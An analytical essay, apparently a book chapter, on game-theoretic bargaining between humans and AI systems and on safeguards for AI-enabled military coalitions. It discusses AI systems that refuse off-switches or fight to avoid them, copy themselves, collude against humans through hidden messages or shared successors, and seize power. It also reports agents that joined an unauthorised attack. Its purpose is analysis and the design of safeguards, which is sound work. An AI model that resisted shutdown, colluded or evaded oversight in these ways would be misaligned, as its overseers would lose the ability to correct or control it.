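Suppose the interior ministry's partners obtain those records and find that the shared AI system started the night-time jobs itself, without orders and for its own purposes. It would then be a party to the coalition instead of a tool, able to refuse orders, copy itself to other machines or turn the robots on all three agencies. The agencies would have to work out whether they could offer it a deal it would prefer to fighting them.

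### Why the two sides might fail to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies to humans and AI the bargaining model that Fearon and Powell used for states. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can plan around what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. The systems could fight without a government of their own by waging a guerrilla or civil war inside existing states, perhaps after learning to act together through strikes, pooled funds and mutual protection.

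As with North and South, war destroys part of the prize, so both sides would gain from some peaceful division. If the AI would win with probability *p* and war would destroy a share *d* of the prize, an acceptable deal gives the AI a share between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed, the range is 0.4 to 0.6.

That range can vanish if the sides disagree about who would win. Humans who are certain of victory will insist on at least 0.8 of the prize, leaving the AI no more than 0.2. The AI will then prefer to fight if it puts its own chance of winning above 25 per cent. Goldstein thinks such overconfidence is likely, because many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile. It would also be hard to correct, because test scores are weak evidence of a system's chances in a war, there has never been a war of this kind, and AI systems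 often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.

Goldstein recognises that two sides can avoid war despite uncertainty if they agree on the odds. If both put the AI's chance of winning at 40 per cent, they can strike a deal however unsure they are of that figure. But humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and each side has reason to bluff. Goldstein recommends better tests of military capabilities and war games that include AI systems. A system might not cooperate with such tests, since by proving that it can break into a network, it would also show the humans which network to repair.

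### When the bargain is about power itself

AI systems are likely to grow stronger, perhaps abruptly, which gives humans a motive for preventive war, to attack before their relative power declines. To weaken that motive, Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. But an AI with aims of its own would probably want to improve itself, and humans would probably want a switch to turn it off, and conceding either changes who would win a later fight.

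Suppose the AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning and war would again destroy a fifth of the prize, so fighting is worth 0.32 to it. Humans promise the AI 0.45 if it first accepts an off-switch. Once the switch is in place, the AI's chance of winning falls to 5 per cent and fighting is worth only 0.04. Humans could then cut its share almost to 0.04, and it would still do no better by fighting. An AI that foresees this will refuse the switch, and will fight if the humans try to install it by force.

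Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat. That may be too pessimistic, since Fearon's point about small concessions, which Goldstein cites, could also apply here. The AI might accept a switch that covered a tenth of its machines, then another tenth, unless one more step would completely shift the balance of power.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

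A war that has begun can still stay limited. Goldstein represents the choice with the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but restraint is a mistake if the other side shows none. With these numbers, a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

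Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, argued that enemies form expectations about each other's behaviour around *focal points*, options that stand out to everyone. People asked to pick the same positive number without talking tend to choose 1. Similarly, armies have stopped at a shoreline or avoided using gas because each side expected the other to recognise that limit.

Such limits work best when they protect something on both sides. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in return for the safety of human ones, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders.

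Some of his remedies work against each other. A territory would give AI systems a recognisable border, but also a base where they could build up their strength. He would also like AI systems to have many different designs so that they find it hard to act together, but if they can't act together, nobody can sign a peace on behalf of all of them.

### Trade instead of mutual attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes letting AI systems make contracts and own property so that they and humans trade instead of attacking each other. Invented payoffs, with the human payoff listed first, show how this could work.

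| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Both therefore attack and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both kept the peace. If trade adds 4 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, each gets 7, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

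The rights make the extra payoff of 4 believable. An AI system has little reason to work for payment if people can refuse to pay or confiscate its earnings, and a system that owns nothing has nothing to lose in a war. Even with the rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. But to choose peace, each side now needs to see only a one in three chance that the other will be peaceful.

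In this example, trade must add more than 2 to the AI's payoff for peace to be worth more to it than attacking. If trade added only 1, peace would be worth 4 to the AI and an attack on peaceful humans would be worth 5. AI systems that could do nearly everything better than people might still gain from trading with them, since the systems' time and computing power would be limited. But that guarantees only some gain, which could be less than the systems would get by seizing the land and energy that people use.

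Trade can also shift power. A system that owns property can spend its earnings on chips, and more chips could improve its chances in a war. Market forces might slow this, because copies of a system cost money to run and compete with one another for the same work, but these limits weaken as energy and computing become cheaper. A person who seeks power also has to recruit helpers, some of whom may reveal the plan. An AI system could use copies of itself instead, and humans would have to notice every serious attempt.

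Human courts can enforce a contract against an AI system only while the state can overpower it. Once the state cannot, the system keeps the contract only if it gains by doing so. The humans' promise to the system is no firmer while the state still has that power, because a government that can enforce an AI's property rights can also cancel them.

Goldstein also proposes a political remedy, either making AI systems citizens of democracies or creating a democratic AI state. He relies on research finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another. But the citizens of those democracies were all human. If an AI citizen could copy itself a million times before an election, a democracy that included it would need a different kind of constitution.

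### Sharing power with a system nobody can remove

Humans may also have to coexist with an AI system that never agreed to a bargain. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers systems that gain power through misbehaviour and that people then can't correct, or could correct only by causing more damage than they are willing to accept. One system might have made so many copies of itself that destroying them all would require shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. Another might control weapons that would make further conflict extremely destructive. People might then compromise with the system or confine it to a limited domain, and so keep part of their power.

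Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt that this would last. A system with long-term goals that has already grabbed power in ways nobody could correct will probably seek more, and will have opportunities to do so for as long as it remains. Even if the system had only a 2 per cent chance each year of taking over, the humans would have about a 36 per cent chance of still sharing power after fifty years.

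The yearly chance could change, because humans could use the time to build better defences or the system could use it to find better attacks. The argument also depends on the system's goals. A system that wanted only a fixed amount of computing power, and already had it securely, would gain little from further conquest, but its neighbours would have to know that this was all it wanted.

### With whom AI systems would ally

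People could have one AI system supervise another and reward it for reporting misconduct, since systems whose goals differ from humanity's probably also have different goals from each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, argues that such systems would join forces against humans, because they could negotiate with one another much faster than with people. Between two meetings with human officials, they could discuss the humans' offer many times and agree on a better one among themselves. The essay compares humans to a tribe that tries to exploit the rivalry between two colonial powers without realising how much more often the two powers talk to each other.

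The essay also describes more exotic ways for AI systems to cooperate. They might hide messages in ordinary text, or reason so similarly that each could predict the other's choice from its own. They might also agree to build a common successor whose values were a weighted mixture of theirs, and hand all their resources to it. The essay assumes that humans can't yet verify what an AI system values, so they could not safely join such an agreement.

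A common successor would undermine the protection humans get from AI systems' mistrust of each other. Suppose humans have a power of 5 and two AI systems have 4 and 3. Without binding promises, all three stay together, just as Three, Four and Five do. If the two AI systems can bind themselves through a successor, the weaker one no longer has to fear that the stronger one will expel it next, so together they can expel the humans. Their shares rise from 33 and 25 per cent to 57 and 43 per cent, and the humans get nothing. But the successor has to be trustworthy, and according to the essay, each system might try to sabotage it in favour of its own values.

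One reader of the essay replied that it ignores AI systems that are partly aligned with humans. These might form a natural coalition around human interests, and the misaligned systems would ally with one another only out of necessity. The reader also disputed the colonial comparison. Colonial powers mostly fought each other, and it seems to have mattered which one a Native American nation sided with. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. The reader did not claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off, so this history is only limited reassurance for humans.

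Another reader pointed out that software services usually process one request and then keep no memory of it. An AI system deployed this way would have no information about who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching, and it would have little opportunity to conspire. But this protection depends on developers actually keeping the systems isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that AI agents can act together without permission, but not that they would keep a bargain when their interests conflicted.

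*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional scenario in which two misaligned systems, one American and one Chinese, combine their copies into a single organisation that spans a Chinese company. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so they keep cooperating. They gain influence over several countries' weapons and then negotiate with a third system, which is loyal to the United States. They agree that the Chinese system will get half of outer space, the misaligned American system a quarter, and the loyal system and its human allies the remaining quarter.

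The two misaligned systems get three quarters of space even though they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. If humans valued every unit of space equally and had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they should accept a quarter only if war would destroy at least 72 per cent of the prize. In the scenario, the loyal system accepts these terms because it dreads the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a small certain share to a gamble. An AI can therefore get better terms if it cares less about destruction than the AI it is bargaining with.

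In one scenario, three AI systems design a fourth to enforce their deal because the balance between them won't last. The enforcer has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. In the first months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power to keep anyone from gaining an advantage. World leaders accept the enforcer partly because they don't understand what it will do. The scenario's author says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, and that he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model.

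### Programs that can read each other

AI systems might be able to make binding promises without building a successor. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. In the game of mutual attack, a player could submit this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace. Otherwise, attack."

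If both players submit this program, both keep the peace and get 3. To cheat, a player has to submit a different program. The other player's program then attacks, and the cheater gets at most 1. Peace is therefore an equilibrium even if the two meet only once, with no court and no chance to retaliate later. Tennenholtz shows that such programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes, some very unequal, in which every player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Mutual attack is also still an equilibrium.

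The rule is brittle, because a single extra space in one program would start a war. Game theorists have since designed more tolerant programs. One of them keeps the peace a tenth of the time without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after about ten steps on average, one keeps the peace without simulating further and the rest copy it. A program that always attacked would face a peaceful opponent only a tenth of the time, so its average payoff would be 1.4, less than the 3 it could have had by keeping the peace.

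Trained neural networks are much harder to read than these programs because their weights are billions of numbers, with no line that shows whether the network will keep a promise. For one network to rely on another's code, at least four things would have to be true.

1. It sees the weights that will actually make the decision, along with the instructions, memory and tools that affect them.
2. It can work out from these how the other will behave, including in situations that nobody has tested.
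3. Nobody can retrain or replace the other system between the inspection and the decision.
4. Each side can inspect the other without gaining a copy that it could use or search for weaknesses.

Secure hardware might help with the first and third conditions by certifying which weights a machine is running, but it wouldn't show what those weights will do. Simulation avoids the need to understand the weights, but only if the simulated system can't detect the simulation and behave better in it than outside it.

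Copies of the same model have a considerable advantage because they can check that their weights match without understanding them, much as Tennenholtz's first program compares two texts. They would still have to compare their instructions and memories, since identical networks can act differently if they have been told different things. So if reading code ever makes alliances possible, copies of one model may form them well before different models do. Humans have no source code to show and would need other ways to make their promises believable.

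### Enforcing terms against the strongest member

A coalition of AI systems could also try to police itself. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that this works only while no single member is more powerful than the rest. The enforcer in the AI Futures scenario avoids this limit by being stronger than everyone it polices, so its makers have to get its goals right.

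Even when the other members are strong enough together, each may hope that someone else will confront the strongest. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, study this problem through the American campaign to acquire Greenland from Denmark. In their model, a NATO member that helps to restrain the United States values the rule against coercion and the chance to support an ally, and it shares the cost with the others who help. A member that stays out avoids the confrontation but loses reputation as more allies take part. If *n* others are already enforcing the rule, the member joins when

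*δB* + *βx* − *K*/(*n* + 1) > *αW* − *γPn*/*N*.

Here *δB* is the value to the member of upholding the rule, *βx* the value of supporting an ally, *K* the total burden of enforcement and *αW* the benefit of staying quiet. The last term is the loss of reputation, which grows with the share of the alliance's *N* members who are enforcing. The threshold *n*\* is the smallest number of others at which the member is better off joining.

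Suppose *δB* is 2, *βx* is 1, *K* is 12, *αW* is 1, *γP* is 5 and *N* is 10. With two others enforcing, joining is worth −1 and staying out is worth 0, so the member stays out. With three, joining is worth 0 and staying out is worth −0.5, so the member joins, which makes the threshold three. Adl and Williams also give a simpler approximation, but with these numbers it gives a threshold above six, so an analyst should use the full condition. A member willing to act alone can help start the process, which is how they interpret Denmark's decision to spend DKK 42 billion on Arctic defence.

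To see how AI models would behave in such a crisis, Adl and Williams had eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game had five rounds, in which all six players chose at the same time from eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution or conceding. Across 3,604 completed games, the researchers varied the language, how the prompt framed the crisis, and whether Russia acted as a spoiler that benefited from division. They defined the escalation rate as the share of choices that were military threats, economic pressure, aggressive statements or threats to leave an alliance.

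| English-language games | Escalation rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral framing | 10.7 per cent |
| Framing that stresses American coercion | 28.6 per cent |
| Framing that stresses law and self-determination | 10.9 per cent |
| Russia not a spoiler | 22.2 per cent |
| Russia a spoiler | 16.1 per cent |

All eight models escalated more under the coercion framing, though the increase was tiny for Claude Opus 4.7 and large for Kimi K2.6. The result for Russia contradicted the prediction that a spoiler would push the alliance below its threshold and cause more escalation. Adl and Williams suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have encouraged the others to show restraint, but they offered this explanation after the fact, and the comparison doesn't measure *n*\* itself. They also report that games that opened with a military threat tended to escalate further, while those that opened with offers tended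 to stay cooperative. This pattern is consistent with a threshold, but also with models simply imitating earlier moves.

The data are seriously flawed because, according to the paper's own classification, a stand-in program instead of the models produced 1,160 of the 3,615 archived game files, and another 270 are uncertain. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as real, so Adl and Williams base their main conclusions on the English ones. But the English sample also includes 317 stand-in games, about one in eight. The paper's most hopeful finding, that the United States sometimes gained what it wanted without coercion, rests on 58 games, 49 of them in Danish or Chinese.

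Even in the real games, the models were playing states. Their choices had no effect on their own computing power or survival, so the results are better evidence of how an AI adviser might react to the wording of a crisis than of how an AI system would bargain for itself.

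## Choosing safeguards and testing a whole arrangement

Once an analyst knows how a coalition could break, they need to find a safeguard that makes breaking it less attractive. Somebody will usually gain by removing the safeguard, so the analyst also has to ask who could remove it. The table matches seven safeguards to the checks a coalition might fail.

| Safeguard | Failed check | Incentive it changes | Who could remove it | Sign of failure |
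|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on how much force one person may direct | Power | A plotter has to recruit other commanders | Whoever sets the chain of command | "Emergency" orders that bypass junior officers |
| Several independent suppliers | Power, control | A disloyal supplier has too little force to win | Buyers who settle on one supplier | Suppliers merge or adopt the same AI model |
| Consent of several parties for critical commands | Expulsion, control | A plotter needs accomplices | Whoever can reissue the keys | One person appoints all the key-holders |
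| AI that follows the law and refuses to help a coup | Expulsion | A plotter can't count on the machines | Anyone who can retrain them | Orders that the AI used to refuse succeed after an update |
| Shared access to advanced AI | Shift in power | Nobody expects to gain a decisive lead | The developer or the data centre's host | One member gets newer models or more computing time |
| Audits | Breaches | Cheating is less likely to pay | Whoever grants the auditors access | Auditors can't examine the version in use |
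| Expiry dates | Shift in power | Members risk less by signing | Members who agree to an extension | Members build up their forces as the date approaches |

Forethought recommends versions of the first six in its study of AI-enabled coups. Expiry dates come from Forethought's work on deals between great powers.

### Dividing command, supply and access

Forethought suggests two ways to keep any one person from directing enough military AI for a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general could use a large force only through them. Alternatively, a large force could act as a unit but carry out orders only after several officials approved them. Larger changes to the force's objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

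Joint approval can cause delays in an emergency. If an order needs five officials, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable within the hour, all five will be reachable only 59 per cent of the time. If any three of the five can approve it, the figure rises to 99 per cent, but a plotter among them then needs two accomplices instead of four.

Nuclear forces already use a similar safeguard called permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization. Patell and Guest note that these locks constrain individuals, while the military as a whole can still launch. Joint approval has the same limit, because it stops a lone official but not a winning subgroup that holds enough of the keys.

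Forethought also considers a ban on AI weapons firing at a country's own citizens. The weapons would be allowed to operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. Only the human army would deal with an insurrection, so its soldiers could still refuse to shoot.

Buying from several suppliers helps only if they are independent. If three robot makers design their machines with the same company's AI, that company could subvert all three fleets. For extra protection, Forethought proposes a human-controlled remote off-switch that works whatever the machine's neural network does.

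Inside an AI company, different teams could handle different stages of development, and several people could review all the code. Engineers could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the weights. The partners could then check that their robots still run the model the auditors examined. The fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty that someone had trained into the model beforehand. Forethought therefore also wants a team of testers to try to plant such a loyalty under realistic conditions, which would test all these measures together.

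Access is harder to share safely, because some abilities are dangerous when many people have them. Forethought would make AI for general strategy widely available but give powerful cyber tools first to the people who defend critical systems. It would have several government bodies oversee military uses, and it strongly opposes giving a single actor exclusive access. Partners can all benefit from a shared hosted model without getting copies of the weights, and having copies would make it easier for a partner to leave the coalition.

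Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it thinks there are some that no leader could remove alone, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software enforces. Others are harder to remove if they barely slow legitimate work. Safeguards might also prevent the opportunities that would first tempt a leader to consider a coup.

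The best time to agree on safeguards is before anyone knows who would benefit from not having them. For example, the defence ministry will accept limits on the robots more readily while it still needs the intelligence service's credentials to use them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The paper defines AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It calls agents without this legal limit "AI henchmen" and argues that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

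A common alternative is to hold the developer or user liable for what an AI agent does. O'Keefe and colleagues support this but consider it a weak safeguard in government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. It would be even weaker after a successful coup, because the plotters may control the courts. An agent that refuses an illegal order can prevent the harm.

Human employees already have such a duty. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces this duty to the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. That law rests on the assumption that agents must obey the law, whatever their employer wants. An employer who can delegate a crime to a machine without this duty escapes that restraint.

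Older proposals involved translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. Future agents could look up the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

If the three agencies' robots refused every illegal order, the intelligence service's credentials would be useless in an illegal attack, even if they were otherwise enough to command the fleet.

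The law may not cover everything that could help a coup, though. Planting a secret loyalty might be legal, so Forethought wants a separate rule against it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Plotters who control the legislature could also change the law first.

Someone also has to decide what an unclear law means. Forethought considers three possibilities and finds a danger in each. If an AI system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people could have intentions that the text doesn't reveal. If the system defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole that it accepts. Forethought mainly advises testing the rules and the systems on as many strange and controversial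 cases as possible before relying on them.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them government power. As with audits, the partners would have to repeat these tests after every update.

### Owning one AI system together

Partners could also own an AI system jointly and agree in advance how it should weigh their interests. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask what such a system should do when its owners have different beliefs. They look for an efficient policy, meaning that no change could improve the outcome one owner expects, given its own beliefs, without worsening the outcome another expects, given its own.

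In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, although one of them will get nothing.

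An efficient robot therefore settles a bet between its owners. After each observation, it chooses the action that maximizes

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *w*₁ is the first owner's starting weight, *P*₁ is the probability that owner's original beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, and *E*₁ is the benefit that owner would now expect from the action. The second owner's terms are defined the same way. If both owners have the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal and the owners' relative weights never change. If their beliefs differ, weight shifts towards the owner who better predicted what the robot observed.

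Suppose two owners start with weights of 0.5 each, and the first gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2. If the event happens, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 80 to 20. If a second event happens to which they gave the same probabilities, the ratio becomes 94 to 6, so an owner can lose nearly all its influence after a few poor forecasts.

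These weights are not necessarily the shares of resources that each owner receives. With weights of 80 to 20, the robot would still give the better forecaster the whole cake, because that scores 0.8 × 30 = 24, while splitting it scores only 20. But if the owners valued every tenfold increase in resources equally, an efficient system would divide its computing time between them 80 to 20.

Critch and Russell note that their result helps only if the owners remain willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets. Suppose the system's computing time is worth 100 and a fight over it would destroy 30 per cent of that value. If each owner had an even chance of winning, each could expect 35 from fighting, so an owner left with 20 after losing its bets would not accept the outcome.

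The owners could agree that neither share will ever fall below 35. If each owner thinks it has a 0.8 probability of getting the larger share, each expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68, under the original rule and 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 35, or 59, with the minimum. That is still better than a fixed 50, and the loser no longer gains by fighting. The minimum would protect the loser only while the loser could still fight on even terms. If the winner used its larger share to build robots, it might soon be able to ignore the agreement.

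An owner could also cheat by tampering with the evidence, for instance by painting the cake. The owners might agree to a bet that one would reject if it knew what the other knew. Critch and Russell avoid this problem by assuming that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

Critch did the research mainly to prevent an arms race between countries that each build their own AI system. Joint ownership is more likely to appeal to these countries if each expects to gain from it, but the paper doesn't cover what happens if the owners keep some control over the system, as coalition partners almost certainly would.

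### AI systems that enforce a deal against their makers

Even with an agreed minimum, the weaker owner has to worry that the stronger one will later break the agreement. Forethought suggests that AI systems could enforce such a deal even against the side that built them. Each side could give an AI system the power to retaliate on its behalf, even when retaliation was no longer worthwhile. Aumann's Colin could then credibly threaten to punish Rowena, because he could no longer give in. Each side could also install a system to damage its own assets if it broke the deal.

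During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a cruder device for nuclear retaliation called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes it as semi-autonomous, though people often call it automatic. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and found no working link to the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official could presumably have decided not to launch, which made retaliation less certain but gave a person the chance to notice a mistake.

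The Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about Perimeter, so it could not have deterred an American attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites former Soviet officers who said the system was meant to influence their own leaders. If a warning was ambiguous, the leaders could wait, because the country could still retaliate if they were killed. An automatic commitment can therefore make its owner more willing to wait, as well as deter an enemy.

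Such a system can also do terrible harm by mistake. If it has a 1 per cent chance each year of punishing an innocent party, the chance that it does so at least once in thirty years is about 26 per cent. If each mistake were as destructive as a war, the partners should accept the system only if it prevented wars more often than it made such mistakes. Forethought thinks AI could respond to a small breach with a small punishment, which would make mistakes less destructive.

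Human supervision doesn't always prevent errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

An enemy could also exploit the system. Patell and Guest suggest that hiding an attack may often be easier than faking one, because jamming a signal can be simpler than forging an authentic message. But with physical sensors such as radar, creating a false alarm may be easier than completely hiding a real attack.

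To bind its makers for long, the enforcer would also have to stop them from building a replacement without the same rules. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that refuse to help develop a successor unless it keeps the guarantee. They warn that such systems would resist corrections people may need to make after an accident. The same technology could make a badly chosen or malicious rule permanent.

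Forethought's other proposal is a military force that the partners build together and AI systems control. Historically, such an enforcer would have been a target for anyone who could capture or influence it. Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI systems could have motives that are easy to check and that nobody can change, but current audits are far from guaranteeing this.

An enforcer strong enough to protect the weakest partner from the others would also let that partner overpower them if it captured the enforcer. Partners A, B and C have powers of 5, 4 and 6. To protect B from A and C, who have 11 together, the enforcer needs a power of more than 7. If it had 7.1 and B captured it, B would have 11.1 and could overpower both of the others. A or C would have an even larger majority if either captured it.

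### Testing a consortium with powers of 5, 4 and 6

Now suppose A, B and C are three governments without such an enforcer. Each has human troops with a power of 2. Robots add 3 to A's power, 2 to B's and 4 to C's, and one company supplies them all. The governments run a joint research project that earns 15 a year, which they divide in proportion to their total power, so A gets 5, B gets 4 and C gets 6.

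The first check shows that the supplier may be stronger than any member. If all the robots secretly obeyed its chief executive, their power would be 9 against the troops' 6. The governments therefore buy each fleet from a different company and require the companies to use independently developed AI. Any one company could then subvert a force of at most 4, against a combined 11 for the rest. The remaining threat is a company that secretly works for a member. If C's robots obeyed A, for example, A would have 9 and could overpower the others' combined 6.

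The second check is whether any party or pair could earn more by leaving. A or B could earn 2 a year alone, and C could earn 3. A and B could earn 8 as a pair, A and C could earn 10, and B and C could earn 9. All of them get more by staying. If leavers could take a copy of the project's research model, though, each party or pair could earn 2 more. A and C could then earn 12 by leaving, compared with the 11 they get now. No other division of the total of 15 would keep everyone in. Each party belongs to two pairs, so the three pairs' shares always add up to 30, but the amounts they could earn by leaving would add up to 33.

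Forethought's design for an international AI project would let two thirds of the founders decrypt the model's weights together. In a consortium of three governments, that rule would let any two leave with the model. The governments instead require all three to take part in decryption. This stops two of them from taking the model, but it also lets any one government prevent the others from restoring it after an accident.

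The consortium passes the third check if nobody can capture robots, because the weaker of any two plotters would be the next victim. But as before, A could scrap one of its own robots to make a plot against C safe for B. The governments therefore agree that nobody may retire robots without the others' consent. A suspicious accident in A's depot should worry C most, because A may have staged it to get around this rule.

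The same coalition fails the fourth check, because A and B could expel C and divide its captured robots so that each had 6.5. The governments respond by making robots erase their software and credentials if captured. Each government also gets a hard-wired off-switch for its own robots only, because a switch that let A disable C's robots could upset the balance.

The off-switches also protect against secret loyalties. If C's robots began to obey A, C could turn them off, leaving A with 5 against the others' combined 6. In the worst case, A would have to turn off its own robots, but C would then have 6, only equal to A and B combined. The remaining danger is that someone steals two switches. If A stole both partners' switches and disabled their robots, it would have 5 against their combined 4.

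The fifth check covers future changes. C is about to open a factory that will add robots with a power of 3.5. C would then have 9.5 against A and B's combined 9, and could expel them both. A therefore has reason to attack before the factory opens, while it and B still have a majority. B has little to lose by joining, because C would expel it later anyway. C might offer to hand over new robots with a power of 1, but the effect depends on who gets them.

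| What C does with the new robots | Powers of A, B and C | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 5, 4 and 9.5 | C expels both partners |
| Gives one unit to B | 5, 5 and 8.5 | A and B can safely expel C |
| Gives one unit to A | 6, 4 and 8.5 | All three stay |

Repeating the fourth check shows that the last option is unsafe. A would now have 4 units of robots. If A had to turn them off because they were disloyal, A and B would have only 6 units between them and C could overpower them, so adding the factory would cause a safeguard that had worked before to fail.

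The governments decide to keep the factory closed until all three agree on a safe way to open it. They set no expiry date for this rule because C could prepare in advance and start production the day it expired. C might still build robots in secret.

The sixth check is whether C's partners would notice a secret buildup in time. C needs slightly more than 3 extra units to overpower them, which would take seven months if a hidden factory made half a unit a month. If the partners need two months to respond, they have five months to detect the factory. With a 30 per cent chance of detecting it each month, they have an 83 per cent chance of stopping C.

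If C succeeds, its yearly income rises from 6 to 15. If it fails, the partners can cut its income to 3, but no lower, because C could earn that much by leaving. C would gain 9 or lose 3, so it is deterred if its chance of being stopped is at least 75 per cent. The governments' monitoring meets that threshold for this factory. A factory twice as fast would need only four months, and the chance of stopping C would fall to 51 per cent. The partners could deter C again by shortening their response to one month and raising the monthly chance of detection to 40 per cent, which would give them a 78 per cent chance of stopping it.

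If A and B received the income that C lost as a penalty, they would gain by falsely accusing C. The consortium could reduce this incentive by spending the money on the shared data centre instead, though A and B would still benefit somewhat.

Robots that follow the law could add further protection, but the rule they follow must be precise. If they refuse to fight in any conflict between members, only the troops count, and each government has a power of 2. Any two could then expel the third without fearing each other. If the robots refuse to attack but defend their own government, two attackers have only their troops' combined power of 4. The defender has at least 4, so no pair can be sure of winning.

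The second rule would be a strong safeguard even if the members stopped fearing betrayal. But it would require robots that can tell an attacker from a defender, and an attacker would have good reason to stage an incident that confused them. C's secret factory might also build robots without the rule.

### What the pledges of 2026 add

AI companies have adopted a few safeguards of this kind but can withdraw most of them on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new promise is easier to keep, which may make it more credible, but it doesn't apply in a close race, when companies are probably under the most pressure to take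 risks.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside an AI company. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Evaluators could make breaches easier to detect, and each company now has some reason to keep its pledge so that the other does too. But detection deters a company only if somebody can act on the evaluators' findings.

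On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help employees and directors restrain an executive who wanted to misuse a company's AI. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that expected a decisive advantage from breaking it would have little to lose except its reputation.

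All three measures concern how companies develop AI. None of them limits how much military force one person may direct, or requires several people to approve an order to robots.
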